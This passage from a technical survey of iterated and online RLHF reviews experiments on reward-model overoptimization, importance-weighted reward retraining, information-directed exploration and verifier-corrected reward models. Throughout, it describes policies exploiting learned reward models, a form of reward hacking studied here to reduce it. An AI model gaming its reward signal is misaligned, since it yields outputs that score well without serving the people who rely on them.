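4. They used this reward model alone or combined it with those from earlier rounds.
5. They chose a starting point for the policy and trained it with PPO for 6,000 steps on a separate set of prompts.

They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds and one with four. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so policies could move more than 200 nats from the SFT model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms). Such a weak penalty gives the policy plenty of opportunity to exploit the reward model.

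Steps 3 to 5 each involve a choice about what to carry over from earlier rounds:

| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, all rounds concatenated, or a sample from every round | Concatenation was best |
| Reward model | Latest, ensemble, or weight average | Similar at 70 million parameters; ensembles gained most from a larger size |
| Starting policy | SFT model, interpolation, or last policy | The SFT model was the most robust |

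### Concatenating the data helped most

To compare the three ways of handling data, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the SFT model each round and used only the latest reward model. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL with all three methods. Concatenating the pairs from every round gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

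Fresh answers help even when the amount of training data stays the same. When the reward model was trained on only the latest pairs, it used 1,000 pairs in both the first and fourth rounds, but it was much harder to exploit in the fourth.

The amount of data also seems to matter. Concatenation provided 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. Sampling from every round kept the total fixed and did only slightly better than using the latest pairs, so the variety of policies that generated the answers probably explains little of concatenation's lead. Including each prompt exactly once in the sample made only a modest difference.

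A single round with 4,000 pairs, all written by the SFT model, would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we cannot tell how much a developer with a fixed labelling budget gains by spreading the labels over several rounds.

Concatenation isn't guaranteed to work best. In the example with three answer lengths, pooling equal numbers of pairs from the old and new policies would teach the simple reward model that length makes no difference, because the model is too rigid to fit both sets at once. Using only the latest pairs would at least teach it the right rule for the current policy. Since concatenation did best in the experiment, these reward models were probably limited more by a shortage of data than by a lack of flexibility.

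With concatenated data and a restarted policy, the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed each round, but only slightly after the third. Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled both rewards to the same mean and variance and compared their whole distributions using *maximum mean discrepancy*. The discrepancy rose again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, and it rose fastest in the first round.

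This measure can also miss disagreements between two reward models, because it compares their score distributions rather than their scores for each answer. The models could have identical distributions and still rank the answers in opposite orders.

### Combining reward models from different rounds

Keeping the old reward models is an alternative to keeping the old data. An *ensemble* scores each answer with all of them and takes the mean. A more cautious version, *worst-case optimization*, takes the lowest score. *Weight averaging* averages the models' parameters into a single network, so only one model has to run on each answer.

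With 70 million parameters, the mean ensemble and weight averaging both improved on the first round, but neither was clearly better than the latest reward model alone. Averaging scores had also helped little in the single-round experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the source of much of this study's set-up.

The example with three lengths suggests why the mean can work poorly. One reward model adds 0.35 per step in length and the other subtracts 0.35, so their mean gives every length the same score. The minimum works better if both models score the medium answer at zero. The short and long answers then each get −0.35 from one of the models, so the medium answer correctly ranks highest. But preference pairs only determine differences between scores, so this result depends on how the developer aligns the two scales.

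At 160 million parameters, the ensemble and worst-case optimization improved more than any other method and came close to concatenation by the fourth round. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores throughout.

### Why an exploited policy may not recover

Restarting the policy from the SFT model led to improvement every round, even though it discards everything the policy learned in the previous one. When training instead continued from the last policy, with the same method of sampling data, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

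Interpolation is a compromise that starts each round partway between the previous round's initial weights and its final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\mathrm{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Setting the interpolation weight η to 1 gives the last policy. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average but remained worse than restarted ones, and interpolation did not fix the seeds that had overoptimized badly. Interpolation worked better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the policy degraded less in the early rounds.

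Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, which makes it hard to repair a policy that has exploited its reward model. If the SFT model writes a good answer to some prompt 1% of the time, a batch of 256 attempts has a 92% chance of containing one. If exploitation has reduced that probability to one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Even a perfect reward model can't help much then, because it almost never has a good answer to score. New comparisons are also less useful, since most are between two bad answers. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which fits this account.

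The KL penalty can worsen exploitation by keeping a continued policy close to a starting point that already exploits the reward model. In these runs the penalty was too weak to have much effect. At a weight of 0.0001, making an answer 10,000 times as probable would lower the reward by less than 0.001 points.

The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would reach a reward model that stays the same when it is retrained on human comparisons of answers from a policy trained against it. Wolf and colleagues connect this to the theory of *performative prediction*, which studies predictors that influence the data they later have to predict. A theorem from that field guarantees convergence if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the predictor cause only small changes in the data. Reinforcement learning can violate the last condition because a small change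 in the reward can lead to a very different policy.

In the three-length example, suppose a developer starts each round from the last policy, uses that policy as the KL reference, and keeps only the latest pairs. The policy will then alternate between two versions. Training the new policy against the −0.35 rule turns it back into the old policy, and retraining the reward model on the old policy's answers restores the +0.35 rule. The true reward is 0.45 in every round.

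### Correcting the reward model without new labels

New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the SFT model that wrote the pairs and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, each pair's loss gets the *importance weight*

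$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other cancels out because it is the same whichever policy wrote the answers.

A medium–long pair gets a weight of 4.5 because the new policy writes long answers 4.5 times as often as the old one. A short–medium pair gets 0.22, and a short–long pair gets 1. Retraining on the old pairs with these weights gives the same −0.35 rule as having labellers compare the new policy's answers.

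Reweighting can only shift the reward model's limited flexibility toward the answers that now matter. It adds no information about answers the old policy never wrote. If the dataset had contained only one or two long answers, the new rule would depend on those few labels.

Long texts make this problem severe. Suppose two answers have 50 tokens each and the current policy makes every token 5% more probable than the SFT model did. The pair's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. If every token is 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.006. A few pairs can therefore dominate training, much as a few stale answers can dominate a policy-gradient update. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the corrected reward model's expected loss on the new policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

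$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the largest weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on a pair and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random noise. With a largest weight of 131, keeping the second term as small as it would be without weighting takes about 17,000 times as many pairs.

In practice, they flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a weight of 131 becomes 1.005 and a weight of 0.006 becomes 0.995. This brings back some bias but greatly reduces the variance.

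Calculating new weights after every update would take too long, so OCRM works in stages. After every 100,000 training samples, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with new weights, reset PPO's value model and optimizer, and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table shows win rates against reference answers after three stages, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge:

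| Starting model and task | DPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM scored highest in every comparison, with much larger gains on summaries than on chat. The first row averages three seeds, and the others each come from one run. The very large gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak PPO run, which scored well below DPO. Retraining the reward model added 19% to the running time in the one case timed.

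### Did the importance weights cause the gains?

Moving the KL reference seems to account for most of OCRM's improvement, about 8 of the 12 points in a single-seed test with Pythia 1B on summaries. Ordinary PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full OCRM method reached 71.7%. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than OCRM did.

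The remaining 4 points may not come from the weights either, because flattening makes all pairs count almost equally. For one pair to count even 10% more than another after flattening, its original weight would have to be $e^{100}$ times as large. Larger powers, which flatten the weights less, didn't reliably help or hurt. With Pythia 1B-deduped, a variant of the same model, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO.

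Retraining itself could explain some of the benefit. A new reward model may have different errors from the previous one, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old model won't necessarily be able to exploit the new one. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of weighting.

OCRM's results also complicate the advice to restart from the SFT model. OCRM always continues from the latest policy, and it improved through five stages, though the last one added only half a point. Its policies probably hadn't deteriorated enough by the end of each stage to need a restart. Its first reward model had about 278,000 training pairs, compared with 1,000 in the first round for Wolf and colleagues, and its KL penalty had a weight of 0.05 in most of the Pythia runs, although the penalty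 weights are not directly comparable because reward scales differ.

### From simulated judges to people and larger models

Both studies follow Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model instead of people to label preferences, so the labels are unusually consistent. In OCRM's experiments, the gold model always picks the answer it scores higher, even when the scores are nearly equal. People disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices, so 1,000 human labels would contain less information than 1,000 from a gold model. Keeping old data should therefore be more valuable with human labels. But if labellers' standards change between rounds, old labels could make the reward model less accurate.

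Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the learned one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that this size gap imitates human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. But both models are language models trained on similar text, so they may share mistakes. A policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to improve, so these simulations could understate overoptimization. As a partial check, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model. OCRM scored 70.4% and PPO 57.0%, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular judge. However, GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, as the gold model had.

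The small policy in the four-round study may not be a serious limitation. Gao and colleagues found very similar amounts of overoptimization across the policy sizes they compared, and Wolf and colleagues cite this to justify using a small policy. But that evidence comes from single rounds, so it doesn't show whether a larger policy would recover more easily after exploiting the reward model. OCRM's gain was at least as large at 6.9 billion parameters as at 1 billion, though the larger model was run only once.

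The size of the reward model is a bigger concern. A 70-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and larger ones are harder to exploit, so the collapse at 200 nats is not a reliable forecast for production systems. The ranking of methods may also change with size, since ensembles went from unremarkable to nearly the best with a 160-million-parameter reward model.

Concatenating the comparison data and restarting the policy both have a precedent with human labels. In their weekly loop with crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues kept the old comparisons and, as Wolf and colleagues note, restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model each time.

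## Can every new human choice update both models, and which comparisons should be requested?

In iterated RLHF, developers collect a large batch of comparisons before they retrain the reward model or the policy, so the labels lag behind the policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) instead update both models after every 64 comparisons. They also choose which answers to compare so that each choice resolves as much uncertainty as possible. In their simulation, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. Theoretical work also supports choosing comparisons deliberately, but its guarantees rest on assumptions that large language models don't fully meet.

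### One training step

The team, at Google DeepMind, started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through SFT. The reward model starts from the same network. A step of the basic online method works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the labeller compares two of the 16 answers, picked at random.
3. The 64 choices update the reward model through the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
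4. The updated reward model scores all the answers. For each prompt, the policy's update uses the labelled pair and the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts, which nobody labels. The update also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each of these, and the second-highest and second-lowest.

The policy therefore learns from 256 pairs using only 64 human choices. The choices affect the policy only through the reward model, so even for a labelled pair, the policy learns from the reward model's prediction and not from the label.

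The policy update uses each pair twice, with each answer taking a turn as $y$ and the other as $y'$. It moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_h \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h})\big)$$

where $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the reward model's probability that a person would prefer $y$. The first term is a REINFORCE update. If the reward model gives one answer a probability of 0.8, that answer gets a signal of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. No signal can be larger than 0.5 in either direction, so a wildly inflated score can't dominate an update.

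The second term is a KL penalty that uses a moving average of the policy as its reference model. Asghari and colleagues call this average the *anchor* and update its parameters by

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With η at 0.99, for example, the anchor would take about 100 steps to reflect 63% of a lasting change in the policy. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the SFT model. OCRM also moves its KL reference, but in occasional jumps.

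### Preventing a late collapse

Earlier online methods tend to improve for a while and then get much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". In their experiments, adding a small positive constant $c$ to every signal gave better results than going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or delaying the collapse with a lower learning rate. Each signal becomes $p - \tfrac{1}{2} + c$. With an illustrative $c$ of 0.02, the signals of +0.3 and −0.3 become +0.32 and −0.28.

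They call this constant an *affirmative nudge* and say only that it is small. With it, training continued without collapsing, and the learning rate was not lowered. They don't explain why it works, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation.

Without the constant, the two signals in a pair sum to zero. The update then favors a larger gap between the two log-probabilities even if both fall, much as DPO does in likelihood displacement. The constant adds a slight push to make both answers more probable.

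This can't be the full explanation, because adding a constant to every signal makes no difference on average when the answers are random samples from the policy, which is why REINFORCE can subtract a baseline. But here the policy generates candidate answers using only the five most probable tokens at each position. When answers are chosen at random from these candidates, the constant on average raises the combined probability of those five tokens at the expense of all the others. This could stop probability from drifting toward tokens that never appear in the samples and so never get a negative signal. One could test this by measuring how much probability lies outside the top five tokens in the period leading up to a collapse.

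### Asking about the pair that divides the ensemble

Choosing pairs at random wastes some of the labels. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, and two of the policy's answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Both give the same reading of the comment, so a labeller's choice between them reveals almost nothing. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which reading people prefer.

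A single reward model can't reliably find the informative pairs. If it predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the first answer, people may be divided, or the model may not have learned what they prefer. Asghari and colleagues distinguish these cases with an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the reward model's backbone (everything below its output layers). If all 100 members predict 50%, their predictions have zero variance, which indicates confidence that people are divided. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would be evidence against half of the members.

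The full method, *information-directed exploration*, calculates this variance for all 120 pairs of the 16 answers and sends the pair with the highest variance to the labeller. The rest of the training step stays mostly the same.

The ensemble is useful only if its members disagree about unfamiliar answers. Each member therefore sums the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Training brings the members' predictions together where there are many labels, while the random networks help keep them apart elsewhere. The ensemble increases the parameter count by less than 5%. However, its members share a backbone, so they may agree on a wrong prediction if the backbone doesn't capture an important difference between two answers. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

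The ensemble doesn't affect the policy's reward, which comes from a separate output network. Wolf and colleagues instead tested ensembles that combined their members' scores to make the reward harder to exploit.

### An earlier experiment favoured a different rule

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing pairs of answers to compare. They updated only the reward model. The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed and generated 100 answers to each prompt, from which the reward model picked the best. The researchers measured uncertainty with an ensemble of ten networks.

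Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind *double Thompson sampling*. Double Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes the answer it ranks highest, then keeps picking members until one ranks a different answer highest, and requests a comparison of the two. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the quality that random pairs gave after 30,000.

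This is likely because the most uncertain pair can be irrelevant to finding the best answer. Suppose a prompt has two good answers and two bad ones, and the ensemble members agree that both good answers beat both bad ones. Half of the members give the first good answer a 40% chance of beating the second, and the other half give it 60%, so the variance is 0.01. For the first bad answer's chance of beating the second, the two halves predict 10% and 90%, so the variance is 0.16. The maximum-disagreement rule therefore selects the two bad answers for comparison, while double Thompson sampling selects the two good ones.

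Asghari and colleagues nevertheless returned to maximum disagreement and don't report testing it against double Thompson sampling. Maximum disagreement may waste fewer labels in their system because the policy improves, leaving fewer bad answers among the candidates, but double Thompson sampling might still have done better.

### How many labels did this save?

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, all using similar update rules and models of about the same size:

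| Method | Who writes the answers for labelling | When the models train | Choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Greatest disagreement |

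Here, "offline" refers only to the labels. The offline method still trains its policy on fresh answers, and a fixed reward model scores them. The periodic method is a form of iterated RLHF.

Each policy's score was its win rate against the SFT model on 1,000 held-out prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Information-directed exploration did best, matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000 labels, or about 310 updates.

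The comparison is less informative about iterated RLHF at this scale because the periodic method doesn't update its policy until it has 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, it is still identical to offline training. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge that shorter rounds work better, but retraining from scratch more often soon takes a lot of compute.

The paper's claim of a thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. To predict results with more labels, they fitted a curve of the form

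$$\text{win rate} = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the results of each method, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curves suggest that information-directed exploration with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the team tested.

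The projection is also very sensitive to $b$. If $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training, a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels grows to a thousandfold gain at one million. If it is 1.8 times as large, the gain at one million is only about 230-fold. The formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%, but in the 2024 experiments every method's curve seemed to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward model.

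In these experiments, a simulator rather than people supplied every choice. It was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. A better answer is more likely to win but doesn't always, so the simulator's labels are noisy, as human labels are. When the 2024 team ran a similar simulator twice on the same question, its choices matched only about 62% of the time on average, as expected if people split roughly 75–25 on each question.

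The simulator also judged the final policies, so they could have exploited its errors without this showing in the results, as can happen with gold reward models. Using real people instead would slow training down, because the method has to wait for labels before each update. If every batch of 64 took an hour, collecting 20,000 labels would take about 13 days. With the offline method, many people could label all the answers in parallel.

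Information-directed exploration requires fewer labels, but not necessarily less computing power, because it generates 32 answers for every label, or about 640,000 answers for 20,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues also say they didn't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method. This fits the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them. A separate reward model can also score new, unlabelled answers, which made up most of the policy's training pairs here. Asghari and colleagues don't identify the versions they tried, so their result doesn't rule out all methods that skip the reward model.

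### Exploration without a reward model

Choosing carefully among 16 answers doesn't help if the policy never writes the best one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that online DPO can get stuck in this way even with only two possible answers. If the reference model rarely writes the better answer, the policy may not discover it for a very long time. For small β, they construct a case in which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, the policy remains at least 0.125 short of the best possible objective value for

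$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is only about six rounds when β is 0.05, but about 134,000 when β is 0.01. On-policy sampling doesn't solve the problem, because the policy starts out as the reference model and inherits its poor coverage.

Their method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds a bonus to the DPO loss to encourage new kinds of answers. In each round, a labeller compares an answer from the current policy with an answer $\tilde y$ from the reference model. XPO then minimizes

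$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{all pairs so far}) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term makes the reference model's answers less probable, leaving more probability for other answers.

The bonus is a form of optimism. In the derivation of DPO, an answer's reward is β times its log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z$, the highest value the objective can reach. If the reward of $\tilde y$ stays the same, a lower probability for $\tilde y$ implies a higher $\beta \log Z$, and so better answers elsewhere. Among policies that fit the labels equally well, XPO therefore favors one that implies a higher $\beta \log Z$. New comparisons then either support that higher estimate or correct it.

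This reverses one of the lessons from training on fixed pairs. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, XPO would favour policy Q because Q makes the reference model's usual answers, A and B, much less probable. Q nearly always writes C, which no one has judged. Favouring Q would be very risky with a fixed dataset, but in online training, labellers would soon compare C with the other answers.

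Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to get within a distance $\delta$ of the best objective value grows in proportion to $1/\delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- The log-ratio between any policy it can represent and the reference model is bounded.
- *Coverability* holds, meaning that some distribution over answers covers every policy the network can represent. The reference model doesn't have to be that distribution.

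Coverability is easy to satisfy in the two-answer example because choosing between the answers at random covers any policy to within a factor of two. The theorem also requires finding the exact minimum of a loss that may have many local minima, and the theorem's bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

The evidence from real models is limited. Xie and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using another model to label the pairs. XPO reached 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2% on ArenaHard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for the same procedure without the bonus. They caution that changing the random seed can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than either gain.

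### What should a new answer compete against?

Optimism can also lead to uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025) show this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, first for VPO, which uses a similar bonus but compares two answers from the current policy.

In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have rewards of 0. VPO measures its optimism relative to a fixed policy that mostly writes the best answer. If the first comparison involves only the two bad answers, it gives no information about how either compares with the best one, so VPO still treats both as promising. The policy keeps writing these two answers, and comparing them with each other never resolves that uncertainty. If β is 0.1 and the largest allowed reward is 1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds.

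XPO avoids this problem by always including an answer from the reference model, but that answer can be too weak for the comparison to be informative. Suppose the reference model almost always writes a useless answer with a reward of 0, while the policy is choosing between answers with rewards of 8 and 10. Both would beat the useless answer more than 99.9% of the time, so the labels would hardly distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the better answer would win 88% of the time.

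Li and Yan prove that XPO's way of choosing pairs can leave the policy slightly short of the best objective value for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, whose bound also grows exponentially with that range.

They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measuring optimism relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed one. The opponent then improves along with the policy. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy grows at most in proportion to

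$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, with no exponential dependence on the other quantities. At a β of 0.1 the exponent is about 0.52, close to the usual $\sqrt{T}$. For the average shortfall per round, 100 times as many comparisons would bring roughly a ninefold reduction.

This guarantee applies to a much simpler problem than training a language model. The problem has no prompts, and the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers. The bound grows with the length of the list. Li and Yan assume Bradley-Terry labels and a reference model that doesn't strongly favour answers that people clearly dislike. They conjecture that removing the exponential terms requires some loss of speed.

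### Starting with the pairs one already has

Developers often have old preference pairs, which they can still use when they begin exploring. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and Saha, 2024) combines existing pairs with new comparisons. Its method shares a name with Song and colleagues' HyPO but, unlike HyPO, requires new labels.

Bose and colleagues prove that their hybrid method needs fewer samples than either offline training or online exploration alone, and they give a matching lower bound. The guarantee still depends on the coverage of the old pairs, but it requires less coverage than purely offline training does. If the old pairs cover little of what a good policy would write, they should only slightly reduce the number of new labels needed.

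### A cautious policy with an exploratory partner

A second policy can handle exploration, so the main policy doesn't have to be optimistic. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) trains such a policy, the *enhancer*, to write answers that would make informative comparisons. Each comparison pairs an answer from the enhancer with one from the previous main policy.

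To find gaps in the data, the method represents each answer as a list of numerical features and records how the features differed in earlier pairs. Suppose 100 pairs differed only in length and one differed only in tone, each by one unit. Adding one to each count for stability makes the uncertainty about 1/101 for length and 1/2 for tone. The enhancer would therefore look for answers that differ in tone.

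The main policy is chosen more cautiously, using all the reward models that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. It maximizes improvement over the previous policy, as measured by whichever of these models gives the smallest improvement. This makes it harder to exploit an error in any single reward model.

Jia proves that the total shortfall over $K$ comparisons grows roughly as $\kappa d \sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ reflects how little a label reveals when one answer is much better than the other. $\kappa$ is about 22 if the largest reward gap is 3 and about 22,000 if it is 10. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a true reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also requires solving the policy's worst-case problem exactly, which is generally intractable for neural networks. The practical version uses alternating gradient steps instead,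 so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

In the experiments, GPT-4 labelled 32 pairs in each of 300 rounds, about 9,600 in total. The scores below are averages over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and maths, with three random seeds:

| Training | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO with an updated reward model | 49.9 | 67.6 |
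| Preference-based policy optimization | 57.1 | 71.8 |

These gains are surprisingly large. For example, LLaMA2-7B's score on MMLU, which largely tests factual knowledge, rose 8.8 points over SFT, even though models learn few new facts from preference labels. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly with newer models.

Removing either the enhancer or the worst-case training lowered the final scores, but removing the worst-case training lowered them more. So in this system, how the policy used the reward model mattered more than which comparisons the labeller saw.

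### Keeping the cost of each update constant

Most of the theory assumes that developers refit a model to all the labels after each new comparison, which gets slower as the labels accumulate. With 20,000 labels, even one pass through the data per refit means processing labels about 200 million times. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each label once and then discards it.

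They build on an earlier method that replaces the old labels with a summary. If $w$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights and $\ell_t$ is the loss on the newest pair, the method sets

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \left\{\ell_t(w) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,(w-w_t)^\top H_t\,(w-w_t)\right\}$$

The matrix $H_t$ measures how strongly earlier labels constrain each combination of weights. A new label can therefore change weakly constrained combinations more than strongly constrained ones.

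Solving this minimization still takes several iterations for each label. Li and colleagues approximate it with a version of *online mirror descent* that has a direct formula, so the time per update stays constant. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of labels either, although the matrix can be large, with about 17 million entries for 4,096 features.

When the method also chooses its comparisons, its policy after $T$ labels falls short of the best one by at most about $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$. Earlier work had proved the same rate for a method that refits to all the data, so this method reduces computation but not the number of labels needed. Li and colleagues report that experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct support the method.

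Their one-pass guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. In practice, this means freezing a pretrained language model and training only its final layer as the reward model. Asghari and colleagues also update their reward model incrementally, but they train its backbone too, so the features change during training and the guarantee doesn't apply.

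## Can the reward model be updated during reinforcement learning without new human labels?

Updating the reward model after every 64 human choices keeps it up to date with the policy, but training has to wait for people to make those choices. Several methods avoid the wait by updating the reward model on the policy's rollouts alone. The case for this is clearest in maths, where answers can be checked automatically. In open-ended chat, the reward model has to learn mostly from its own scores, and the reported gains are either small or hard to explain.

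### What a reward model can learn from its own scores

Suppose a reward model gives a wrong answer a score of 2 and a right answer a score of 1. If the pair is labeled using the model's own ranking, the wrong answer is marked as preferred. The Bradley-Terry loss on this pair starts at 0.31, and training lowers it by widening the gap between the scores. At a gap of 3, the loss is 0.05, but the reward model favors the wrong answer more strongly than before. A policy that judges its own answers can have the same problem.

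A reward model can improve by training on its own labels if most of them are right and the errors are scattered. What it learns from the right labels can then correct some of the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning makes this less likely because the policy moves toward answers the reward model overrates, so the errors become concentrated among the highest-scoring answers and follow a common pattern.

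So the main thing to look for in each method is information that the reward model didn't already have.

### Cooper uses an answer checker

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) get this information from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. They first tested it on 1,098 labelled solutions, half of them correct. Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. But it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't read the format of the answer, so its recall was 63%.

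Math-Verify rejects some correct answers, so a policy trained only on its output gets no reward for them. A learned reward model can recognize more of these answers, but the policy can exploit it. Cooper scores answers with a reward model and uses Math-Verify to keep correcting that model during training.

The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the solution. Hong and colleagues trained it on 58,700 solutions on which Math-Verify and a language model acting as a judge had agreed. Each step of reinforcement learning then works like this:

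1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. GRPO updates the policy with these scores.
3. For each problem, Cooper picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts.
4. An assistant model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. Math-Verify checks the result, and the assistant tries again if the answer is still right.
5. The two solutions form a preference pair, which updates the reward model through the Bradley-Terry loss. Cooper skips problems that yield no valid pair.

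The assistant is a copy of the starting policy, so the pairs don't bring in knowledge from a stronger model. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

With a frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on Math500 began to collapse around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. Hong and colleagues report an average score of 38.91 for this run, but the five scores they list average 29.2, so the damage may be worse than reported. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

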